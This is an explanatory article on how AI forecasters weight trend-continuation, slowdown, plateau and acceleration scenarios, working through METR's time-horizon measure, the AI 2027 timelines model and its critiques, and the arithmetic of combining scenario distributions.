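# Weighting growth, slowdown, plateau and acceleration scenarios in AI forecasts

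## What a weighted mixture of growth scenarios is

A weighted mixture of growth scenarios is a forecast that combines several hypotheses about how something will grow. In forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), the usual hypotheses are that progress continues on its present trend, slows down, levels off, or speeds up. The forecaster works out what each hypothesis implies, assigns it a probability, and combines the weighted results into one distribution. The method suits questions about events some years away that depend on whether a trend changes, such as when AI will match the best software engineers. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an essay on method from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, describes one such calculation. It starts from a straight line on a graph and adds a term for the chance that the line changes course.

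### One question, three answers

Suppose someone asked in early 2025 how long a software task AI could complete in the spring of 2030. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and "complete" means succeeding four times out of five. By that standard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of early 2025, could handle tasks of about fifteen minutes.

One forecaster assumes task length will keep doubling about every seven months, as it has since 2019. Nine doublings between early 2025 and the spring of 2030 would turn fifteen minutes into 128 hours, which is about three working weeks, or a little over five days of nonstop work. The AI Futures Project, extending the same trend, gets week-long tasks in 2030.

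Another forecaster expects little change. AI now loses its way on long projects and gets stuck repeating steps, and she sees no particular reason for that to end soon. Her answer is an hour or two.

Their colleague puts a 40% probability on the trend continuing, 25% on a slowdown, 10% on a plateau and 25% on an acceleration. He then estimates how likely various task lengths would be in each case. The table shows his working, with numbers invented for illustration.

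| Growth regime | Weight | Under a working day (8 hours) | Over a working week (40 hours) | Over a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continuation | 40% | 0% | 90% | 5% |
| Slowdown | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Plateau | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Acceleration | 25% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Mixture | 100% | 20% | 66% | 17% |

He ends with a 66% chance that AI can complete tasks longer than a working week. That is 40% of 90%, plus 25% of 20%, plus nothing for the plateau, plus 25% of 100%. He also gives a one-in-five chance that AI still cannot manage a full working day, and a 17% chance that it can complete tasks longer than a working year. Neither of his colleagues' answers includes both of these possibilities.

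Each of the first four rows describes a *growth regime*, a hypothesis about how a measure of AI capability will grow. A regime's *component* is the probability distribution the forecaster would hold if he knew that regime to be true, and the last three columns give a few points from it. The *weight* is the probability he gives to the regime, and the weights sum to one. The *mixture*, in the bottom row, is the sum of the components, each multiplied by its weight.

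Keeping weights and components separate makes it easier to see where two people disagree. They may accept the same four components and still give very different forecasts, because one thinks acceleration is likely and the other does not. For example, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that one weakness of their earlier method is that people strongly disagree about how much the trend will speed up, which can produce vastly different predictions.

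### The time horizon and its trend

The 2030 question uses a measure called the *time horizon*. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tests what AI can do unaided. Its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI succeeds with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%.

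To measure an AI's 50% time horizon, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, so a value from an expert is used instead. The AI then attempts every task, normally six times, and METR uses its successes and failures to fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

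GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, has an estimated 50% time horizon of four minutes. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, this means that GPT-4, working alone, succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person about four minutes, such as looking up a fact on Google.

A time horizon measures task length by how long the tasks take people, not by how long an AI can keep working. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could split them up. METR also warns that its tasks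 are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs involve other people and a good deal of background knowledge, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do an employee's day of work.

Most later forecasts start from METR's March 2025 finding that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows a little more than threefold in a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision that used 228 tasks instead of 170, left the long-run doubling time roughly unchanged at 196 days. But the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, or about sevenfold and seventeenfold growth per year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in that release, at five hours and 20 minutes for 50% reliability, with a confidence interval from just under three hours to just over twelve.

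By May 2026 the models had outgrown METR's tasks, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next measurements appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The same article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot, close to January's figure of 131 days. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When researchers asked them to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful.

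Statisticians and critics still disagree about what these numbers mean. Nguyen and Fithian find that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time looks more robust, changing by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026).

### The four growth regimes

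*Trend continuation* means that the doubling time stays the same. Growth is then exponential and appears as a straight line on a chart where every doubling has the same height. The forecaster still has to say which trend continues, since doubling times of seven months and four months give very different forecasts for 2030.

In a *slowdown*, or subexponential growth, the horizon keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. One argument for a slowdown is that the recent speed-up came from training models to carry out long chains of actions, which AI companies began doing in 2024. METR's researchers allowed that this might be a one-time boost from easy gains, after which growth would slow again, but they thought it more likely that such training would raise the growth rate. Another, more general argument is that returns diminish. In the model that the AI Futures Project describes,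 diminishing returns set in only when the growth of computing power slows in 2029.

A *plateau* means that growth stops at or near some ceiling. Forecasters usually picture it as a logistic curve, or S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens. A plateau is hard to recognize early because the first part of an S-curve looks exponential. The rate of growth on a logistic curve depends on how much room is left below the ceiling. If the ceiling is a task length of 1,000 hours, then 99.9% of the room is left at one hour, and growth runs at 99.9% of its full exponential rate. The rate is still 99% at ten hours and 90% at 100 hours, and it doesn't fall to half until 500 hours. A shortfall of 1% or even 10% is too small to detect when the confidence interval runs from three hours to twelve.

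METR does not fit a logistic curve to its trend because it has seen no evidence of slowing, and because with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences would produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the chart, but it is not evidence against a ceiling. A forecaster who gives weight to a plateau has to base that weight on something other than the trend so far.

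*Acceleration*, or superexponential growth, means that each doubling takes less time than the last. The AI Futures Project argues for it by analogy with how people handle long projects. People use planning, memory and the ability to learn new skills to break a large project into small ones, and these abilities work for projects of almost any length. An AI that acquires them should therefore need fewer new skills to get from one-year tasks to hundred-thousand-year tasks than it needed to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks. Another argument is that AI may speed up the research that produces better AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The estimate covers only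 one company and its range is wide, but it is directly relevant to how much weight acceleration should get.

### Anchoring and naive extrapolation

Forecasters propose mixtures to guard against two opposite errors. One is *anchoring*, which means staying too close to a starting value, here the present state of AI or its past rate of change. The forecaster who answered "an hour or two" anchored on the present state.

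Anchoring on a past rate is harder to spot, because the forecast does contain growth. In March, Cotra (2026) reviewed her January forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The recent trend might have been faster, so she raised her median guess to 24 hours, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about twelve hours, and she judged her software forecasts "much too conservative". That estimate is very noisy (its confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours), so it does not prove her January forecast wrong. Still, she had seen signs of a faster trend and set her median only a few hours above what the slower one implied.

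*Naive extrapolation*, the opposite error, extends a fitted trend without allowing for the chance that it bends. If extended, the seven-month line reaches year-long tasks around 2035 and tasks as long as a human life around 2040. The result also depends heavily on which years of data the forecaster uses. The AI Futures Project recounts a calculation in which the line for 2019 to 2025 reaches tasks of one working month in 2030, while the line for 2024 and 2025 alone reaches them in 2027. Some critics object to extrapolation altogether. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's measure greatly overstate what AI can do in real research work.

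A mixture counters both errors by making the forecaster assign a probability to each scenario. Someone inclined to anchor on the present has to say how likely acceleration is, and unless she says zero, some of her probability moves to task lengths far beyond today's. Someone inclined to extend the trend line has to say how likely slowdown and plateau are. How much this helps depends on the weights, and a forecaster who puts 98% on trend continuation is still essentially extrapolating.

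### Scenario lists and error bars

Two other kinds of forecast look similar to a weighted mixture. Some organisations publish several scenarios for the same year without attaching probabilities to them. A planner can test a policy against each scenario, which is often their purpose, but she has to supply her own weights to work out how likely AI is to complete week-long tasks by 2030. A single detailed scenario gives her even less information. AI 2027 follows one path, and the year in its title was the most likely single year in the AI Futures Project's full model for the arrival of AI that codes as well as the best humans. The median was later, December 2028 for the group's in-house forecaster.

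A single trend with error bars can also be mistaken for a weighted mixture. METR's doubling time of 131 days has an interval from 107 to 161 days, and every value in that interval describes steady exponential growth. On a log scale, these forecasts are straight lines with different slopes, and none of them levels off or curves upward. Wider error bars would add steeper and shallower lines, but they would still be straight.

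Cotra's forecast had error bars of this sort around one central path. She could instead have represented her doubt about the trend with two components. One would have centred on about 20 hours, the result of extending the long-run rate. The other would have followed the doubling time of 109 days that METR's data then gave for the period since 2024. At that rate, five hours becomes about 60 by the end of 2026, which is well above her 80th percentile.

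The AI Futures Project used both error bars and regimes, in separate steps. It first replaced point estimates with distributions to express uncertainty about the quantities in the model. For example, one expert gave an 80% interval of 16 to 4,000 hours for the time horizon an AI would need to match human coders. The project then added a term for a possible change in the trend, and only this second step added paths that bend to the forecast.

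## How each growth scenario becomes a dated path

To turn a growth scenario such as "acceleration" into a year, a forecaster has to choose a starting point, a speed, an exact curve and an endpoint. The published timelines model behind AI 2027 includes these choices and the reasons for them, so readers can redo the arithmetic.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts when the first *superhuman coder* will arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Under the full definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

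They built two models. The simpler one extends METR's time horizon trend until it reaches the length they think a superhuman coder needs. The other, which Lifland trusts more, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

### From 15 minutes to ten years

These are Lifland's inputs to the simpler model. He and Jurkovic count horizons in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year.

| Quantity | Central value | 80% interval |
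|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the start, at 80% reliability | 15 minutes | none |
| Length of the first doubling | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Time horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The path starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months and extended it as a long-term rate. Their choice is a compromise between METR's seven-month trend and the 3.5-month doubling time from 2024 onward, which was based on few models.

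The task length an AI must reach is much less certain. Lifland starts from six months, because an AI that can fairly reliably do six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects. He then raises the figure to ten years to allow for the differences between METR's tasks and real work. METR's tasks come with clearer feedback, and the people METR timed were competent but weren't the best in the world and didn't know the code. On issues from METR's own repositories, people like these took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code.

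Jurkovic uses a much lower threshold of a month and a half, or about 240 hours. He points out that the people METR timed have a horizon of only about 90 minutes when METR scores them the way it scores an AI. An AI might therefore be better than people at much of their coding long before its measured horizon reaches ten years.

The program runs thousands of simulations. In each one, it draws new values for the uncertain quantities and picks one of three curve shapes. It picks a steady or accelerating curve nine times out of ten.

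### How long the doublings take

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the slowing case it takes 10% more. Call the length of the first doubling *T* and the ratio between one doubling and the next *r*, so that *r* is 0.9, 1 or 1.1. The time for *n* doublings is then

T + rT + r²T + … + rⁿ⁻¹T.

Multiplying this sum by *r* moves every term along one place. Subtracting the new sum from the old one therefore cancels everything except the first term of the old and the last of the new, which leaves T − rⁿT. Dividing by 1 − r gives

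time for *n* doublings = T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

When *r* is 1 the formula would divide by zero, but every doubling then takes *T*, and the total is simply nT.

An increase from 15 minutes to ten years, or 20,000 hours, is 80,000-fold and takes 16.3 doublings. Reaching Jurkovic's 240 hours takes 9.9 doublings. The table shows how long each curve takes if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The years count from April 2025 and exclude all later adjustments.

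| Curve | r | To 240 hours | To 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 0.9 | 29 months (2027) | 37 months (2028) |
| Steady | 1.0 | 45 months (2028) | 73 months (2031) |
| Slowing | 1.1 | 71 months (2031) | 168 months (2039) |

The three curves start at the same speed and diverge slowly. By the sixteenth doubling, though, each doubling takes less than a month on the accelerating curve and almost 19 months on the slowing curve.

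The choice of curve also determines how much the requirement for a superhuman coder affects the forecast date. Lifland's requirement is more than 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference adds eight months on the accelerating curve, 29 months on the steady curve, and about eight years on the slowing curve. Two forecasters who disagree widely about the requirement can therefore give similar dates, as long as both expect acceleration.

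Even the steady curve depends on a judgement about which trend will continue. If the doubling time is METR's seven months instead of 4.5, the same 16.3 doublings take 114 months and end in 2034.

### The curve that becomes infinite

On the accelerating curve, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as the doublings pile up, so the total time never exceeds T/(1 − r). With Lifland's values that is 4.5 divided by 0.1, or 45 months. An unlimited number of doublings fits into those 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite at the start of 2029. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon after *t* months:

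horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58).

At 45 months the bracket is zero. Beyond that the formula has no sensible value, and entering a date in 2030 produces a complex number.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal centred a long critique on this in June 2025. The infinity point depends only on *T* and *r*, not on how capable AI is at the start or how capable a superhuman coder has to be. An AI starting with a horizon of one nanosecond would still pass a threshold of a trillion years before the end of 2029.

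Another reader had already run a similar test on the full simulation, replacing the 15-minute start with 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035. The formula explains both results. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings, which take more than 13 years on the steady curve but only eight months on the accelerating curve, because almost all of the extra doublings happen just before that curve reaches infinity.

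Lifland at first defended the result because a median of 2035 is far from 2027. He then agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low. In a later reply, he and his colleagues argued that the test should not change the starting horizon alone. The difficulty of the next doubling should depend on what AI can already do, they argued, so a much shorter horizon should also mean a much longer first doubling, which would shift the whole curve to the right. Running the 10% rule backwards from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds gives a first doubling of about 16 years.

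In a May 2025 appendix to Lifland and Jurkovic, Lifland writes that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth, because the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. He revised the model so that acceleration could begin partway along a path and became more likely as the horizon grew. Titotal found this version odd as well. A recent speed-up in METR's data could no longer support it, since many of the new paths still began with steady growth.

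The reply deals with the nanosecond test but doesn't explain where the 10% came from. With the same first doubling, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months if the ratio were 0.95, and after 30 months if it were 0.85. The original model fixed the ratio at 0.9 in every accelerating run. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland called this choice crude and said that 0.9 had seemed reasonable. Titotal also fitted a different accelerating curve to METR's data. It matched the past about as well as a fitted version of the model's curve, but it gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, when the fitted version of the model's curve was already infinite.

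The ratio matters just as much in the model's successor. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the equivalent number could move the date when AI fully automates coding from 2028 to 2049.

### Whether a time horizon can be infinite

Some of the disagreement is about what a time horizon means. Titotal reads an infinite horizon as the ability to do a task that would take a person forever, and finds the idea unreasonable. The AI Futures Project takes it to mean that an AI succeeds often enough at every task people can do, however long, so an AI better than the best humans at everything would qualify. If such an AI will exist at some definite date, the horizon must become infinite by then, which steady doubling can never achieve. Lifland adds in the AXRP interview that a sudden jump from steady growth to infinity would be strange,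 so he expects some acceleration beforehand.

The argument depends on how the test treats failure. METR measures a task's length only from the people who finished it, and ignores how many failed. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, gave the example of a kind of task that only one person in 10,000 can do, and that takes that person an hour. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time is far better than almost everyone, yet its 50% horizon on such tasks would be less than an hour. Lifland prefers a definition in which the human always finishes eventually. Lifland and Jurkovic had already conceded in a footnote that horizons may never become infinite if success keeps falling as tasks get longer, as it does for people.

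Very long horizons, and a good deal of acceleration on the way to them, would still be possible in that case. The argument for a trend that goes vertical in early 2029 is much weaker than the argument for doublings that gradually get easier.

### Cost, release lag and automated research

The curve gives the date at which AI can do long enough tasks. Three adjustments turn it into the date of a superhuman coder.

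The AI also has to be 30 times faster and cheaper than people. Lifland estimated from past falls in the price of AI that an AI that started out as slow and expensive as a person would take 6.9 months to get there. In METR's tests, AI was already perhaps five to ten times cheaper than people on average, and about five times faster, so he cut the figure to four months. He then subtracted 1.2 months because METR tests public models, and companies may have better unreleased ones.

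The remaining adjustment is much larger. As AI improves, it speeds up the research that improves it. Lifland assumed that AI was making progress in algorithms 1.1 times as fast at the start, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Between those points the speed-up was supposed to grow exponentially, from an extra 0.1 to an extra 7.5:

speed of algorithmic progress = 1 + 0.1 × 75^f,

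where *f* is the share of the journey already completed. Halfway along, algorithms improve 1.87 times as fast. They account for half of all AI progress in the model and computing power for the other half, so progress as a whole runs at the average of 1.87 and 1, or about 1.4 times its normal speed.

On the steady curve, the doublings take 73 months at the normal rate of progress, and cost and speed add four, for a total of 77. The speed-up shortens this to about 50 calendar months. Each doubling still requires 4.5 months of normal progress, but the calendar time per doubling falls from a little over four months at the start to about one month at the end.

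This is why the curves' names are misleading. The "exponential" curve accelerates as soon as research automation is included. Even the "slowing" curve eventually speeds up, as its doubling time lengthens from about four months to about nine, then shortens to about five. These figures leave out a slowdown in computing power that the model assumes from 2029. Reading the weights as a 45% chance of acceleration therefore underestimates how much acceleration the forecast contains. After titotal pointed this out, the AI Futures Project added a note to its write-up that the labels apply before research automation.

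Lifland told AXRP that his models measure growth in the time horizon against *effective compute* rather than calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the leading AI, scaled up for better algorithms and data. "Exponential" means that each doubling of the horizon requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor. If effective compute starts growing faster, the horizon will double in less time, even though the relationship between them hasn't changed.

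The program also had a bug that left out the step of subtracting one before interpolating and adding it back afterwards, so at the halfway point algorithms improved 3.06 times as fast instead of 1.87. On the steady curve, this shortens 50 months to about 41. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the bug shifted the model's median by about nine months.

Even after that correction, the model made a deeper mistake. It assumed that AI which doubles researchers' productivity will double the rate of algorithmic improvement for as long as it is in use, but progress gets harder as the easy improvements run out. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives the example of an AI that makes research a million times faster but makes very little progress because the algorithms are already almost as good as they can be. His May 2025 revision accounted for these diminishing returns, which made the model's median 13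 months later.

The successor model handles them more fully. Its median for full coding automation is three to five years later than the April model's, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) attributes the difference mainly to the treatment of research automation. The April model's largest known error was therefore in a step that applied to all three curves, so changing the weights would not have corrected it.

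### The ceiling on RE-Bench

None of the three curves levels off. Even on the slowing curve, any number of doublings takes a finite time, so all three curves eventually reach every threshold.

The other model does contain a curve with a ceiling, but the ceiling is on a test score. RE-Bench gives people and AI research engineering tasks such as making a program run faster, and scores how good the result is. The median human score is 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. On the five tasks that Lifland and Jurkovic used, the best AI of early 2025 scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. They assumed that scores would follow a logistic curve:

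score = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))).

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* is how steeply the curve rises, and *m* is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling. They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve. They chose the ceiling by judgement, drawing it from a bell curve with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and fitted the rest of the curve to the data. The resulting curve reached 1.5 during 2026.

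Moving the ceiling by 0.25 moved that date by only about half a year. Titotal objected that every ceiling Lifland and Kokotajlo tried was well above 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 the score would never reach 1.5. When titotal used a program to fit the ceiling to the data alone, the result was a ceiling that AI had almost reached already. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that this was no more believable, since solutions scoring 1.0 already existed and higher scores were clearly possible. That is a good reason to reject the lowest ceiling, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is 2.0. The midpoints of the estimates in the RE-Bench paper average 1.67, which is below the range they tested.

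The simulation used saturation dates from intervals that Lifland and Jurkovic entered themselves, not directly from the fitted logistic curve. Lifland's interval was September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026. They described the curve as one influence on these judgements. The successor model has no RE-Bench step.

### Ceilings on capability

A test score can level off because it has reached the test's ceiling, even while the AI keeps improving. The RE-Bench model depends on this, since Lifland counts the remaining progress from the point where the RE-Bench score levels off. AI still has to handle longer projects, larger codebases, vague instructions and several other difficulties before it counts as a superhuman coder. Lifland's central estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 rate. METR's own tasks saturated in a similar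 way in 2026.

The model has to represent a plateau in capability as a ceiling on the time horizon itself. With the 1,000-hour ceiling from the earlier S-curve example, a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, AI would reach Jurkovic's 240 hours after 46 months, less than two months later than with no ceiling. It would never reach Lifland's 20,000 hours.

A plateau is awkward to include in a forecast made of dates because a path that stops short of the threshold has no arrival date. The forecaster has to assign that path's probability to "never". Leaving such paths out means assuming that every path eventually reaches the threshold, as the April 2025 time horizon model does.

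### A slowdown in computing power

Growth can also slow because its inputs grow more slowly. The *Dec 2025 Update* lists limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. The April 2025 model assumed that computing power would grow at half its previous rate from 2029, because companies could not keep raising their spending so quickly. Progress by human researchers would slow at about the same time. This makes the slowdown abrupt, rather than gradual as in the slowing curve, where each doubling is a little harder than the last.

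Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how much such a bend should matter. In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used for training and on the quality of algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need computing power too. If ideas get harder to find in the way economists usually assume, algorithms settle into improving at a rate proportional to the growth of computing power for experiments. Both influences on the horizon then depend on the same input. Since the horizon and computing power each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, it follows that

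growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of computing power,

with *c* constant. If computing power grows half as fast, each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long.

Whitfill and his co-authors checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. More computing power raised the horizon at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. The gains were somewhat smaller for the largest models, but correcting for how efficiently each model had been trained removed much of that difference. They don't consider the evidence decisive.

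They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which computing power grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

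Whitfill and colleagues get this result by assuming that computing power, not research labour, limits improvements in algorithms. This assumption rules out the feedback in which AI researchers speed up AI research, which shortens every path in the AI 2027 model. The delays they forecast therefore depend on that feedback staying weak.

Under their rule, before any research automation, the effect of a slowdown depends on the curve. Suppose computing power grows half as fast from January 2029. On the steady curve, AI's horizon has doubled ten times by then, to 256 hours. It has just passed Jurkovic's threshold, so his date doesn't change. The 6.3 doublings left before Lifland's threshold now take nine months each, which moves his date from 2031 to 2033. On the slowing curve, the horizon has doubled only about seven times and is still short of both thresholds, so both dates move later. The accelerating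 curve isn't affected, because it becomes infinite just as the slowdown begins.

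## How the paths are combined into one distribution

With central values for every input, the accelerating, steady and slowing curves reach Lifland's threshold after 37, 73 and 168 months. Lifland gave these curves weights of 45%, 45% and 10%. The weighted sum from the 2030 example works for arrival dates too. The chance that a superhuman coder has arrived by a given date *t* is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t), or F(t) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(t).

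Here Fᵢ(t) is the same chance if regime *i* is true, and wᵢ is that regime's weight. If exactly one of the regimes is true, the laws of probability require this rule.

If each curve had one exact arrival date, F(t) would stay at zero until 2028, then jump to 45%, to 90% in 2031, and to 100% in 2039. But Lifland is also unsure how fast each curve starts and how far it has to go, so F(t) rises gradually instead.

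### Running the simulation

With several uncertain inputs, it is easier to simulate the mixture than to write down a formula for each Fᵢ(t). One run has four steps:

1. Pick a regime at random according to the weights. For example, draw a number between 0 and 1, and use the accelerating curve if it is below 0.45, the steady curve if it is between 0.45 and 0.90, and the slowing curve otherwise.
2. Draw a value for each uncertain input, such as the length of the first doubling.
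3. Follow the path to the threshold, make the later adjustments, and record the date.
4. Start again.

After thousands of runs, the share of recorded dates before *t* is an estimate of F(t). When Lifland revised the model in May 2025, he used 5,000 runs to measure the effect of each change and warned that the resulting medians were not precise to within a month or two.

Lifland and Jurkovic drew most inputs from lognormal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, so a value twice the median is as likely as a value half the median. titotal points out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the median of the sum of two lognormal quantities is larger than the sum of their medians. A run with every input at its median is therefore a poor guide to the median result.

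The spread of the combined distribution also depends on whether the program draws the inputs independently. In the RE-Bench model, Lifland and Jurkovic gave the remaining gaps a correlation of 0.7, because an AI that struggles to cross one gap will probably struggle with the others. Independent draws would let long and short gaps cancel out. With seven equally uncertain gaps, a correlation of 0.7 makes the standard deviation of the total about 2.3 times as large as it would be if the gaps were independent.

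Their time horizon model did not link the regime to the first doubling time in this way, but drew the doubling time from the same distribution whichever curve it had picked. Strictly, F₁(t) should use the doubling times that are plausible if growth is accelerating, because a short current doubling time is more likely if acceleration has already begun.

### The shape of the result

Suppose that only the first doubling time is uncertain, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval from 2.4 to 8.5 months, which is close to Lifland's. Without research automation and the other adjustments, the chances of reaching his threshold are as follows.

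| By the end of | Accelerating (weight 45%) | Steady (45%) | Slowing (10%) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 41% | 6% | 0% | 21% |
| 2030 | 89% | 45% | 4% | 61% |
| 2035 | 99% | 87% | 30% | 87% |
| 2040 | 100% | 97% | 60% | 95% |

The median is December 2029, after about 57 months. None of the three central paths arrives anywhere near that date.

This mixture has a single peak, although a mixture can have a separate one for each regime. Two bell curves of equal weight and width produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. On a logarithmic scale, the centres of the accelerating and steady curves are only about 1.4 standard deviations apart, so uncertainty about the doubling time makes the curves overlap enough to form one peak.

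If the 80% interval for the first doubling were only 3.5 to 5.8 months, the distribution would peak in 2028 and again in 2031, with a low third peak around 2038. The median would fall in early 2030, near the low point between the two main peaks. In such a case the median is a poor summary, and readers learn more from seeing the components separately. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on forecasting how long patients live, says that experts' distributions can be presented separately in some cases, but notes that a larger model often needs a single distribution as input.

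The long right tail is harder to remove, because arrival could be decades away but can't come much earlier than the present. In Lifland's full April 2025 time horizon model, the most likely year was 2026 and the median was August 2027. The 80% interval ran from October 2025, less than two years before the median, to 2039, more than eleven years after it.

Suppose the forecaster gives 10% to a permanent plateau below the threshold and shrinks the other three weights in proportion. F(t) then approaches 90% but never reaches it. The median moves only from December 2029 to June 2030, but the distribution no longer has a 90th percentile. The average arrival date becomes infinite, as it would with any weight on a permanent plateau, even 0.1%.

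This is one reason forecasters report medians, and why an upper limit such as ">2050" is convenient. It covers both arrival in 2060 and no arrival at all. Lifland and Jurkovic used it for several 90th percentiles, and four days after publication they changed one of them from 2050 to >2050. They also assumed that no catastrophe, government restriction or voluntary slowdown would occur. Because they excluded those futures rather than counting them as "never", the curve can still reach 100%.

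Averages also fail as forecasts of how long a task AI will be able to do in, say, April 2030. In the example, the accelerating curve has become infinite by then in every run where the first doubling took less than six months. These make up about a third of all runs, so the average time horizon across all runs is infinite.

### Spread within regimes and between them

A mixture is uncertain both because the forecaster doesn't know which regime is true and because she wouldn't know the exact date even if she did. Variance separates the two exactly. Let μᵢ and σᵢ be the mean and standard deviation of regime *i*'s arrival date, and let μ be the mean of the whole mixture. Then

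total variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

The left-hand sum is the average variance within regimes, and the right-hand sum is the variance between their means. In the three-curve example, the first makes up 54% of the total variance and the second 46%, so finding out which curve was right would remove 46% of the variance on average.

The slowing curve has a weight of only 10% but contributes 59% of the variance, because its mean is almost ten years later than the mixture's and variance squares that distance. The standard deviation of the arrival date therefore mostly reflects the least likely curve. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the wait counts equally, the slowing curve's contribution falls to 28%. The split of variance hardly changes, at 52% within regimes and 48% between them. If a permanent plateau is possible, the variance is undefined, and the forecaster has to treat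 the probability of "never" separately.

### Averaging the inputs

Mixing keeps the hypotheses separate until the end, but a forecaster can also average them first and run the model once. Lifland and Jurkovic did something like this when they merged METR's two doubling times, 7 months and 3.5 months, into 4.5 months. They also factored in a figure of 2.5 months from a separate set of software tasks, SWE-bench Verified.

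With doubling times of 2.5, 3.5 and 7 months, the steady curve reaches Lifland's threshold in 2028, at the start of 2030, and in 2034, respectively. With the merged doubling time, it does so in 2031. A mixture would have kept all three dates and given each a weight that readers could dispute.

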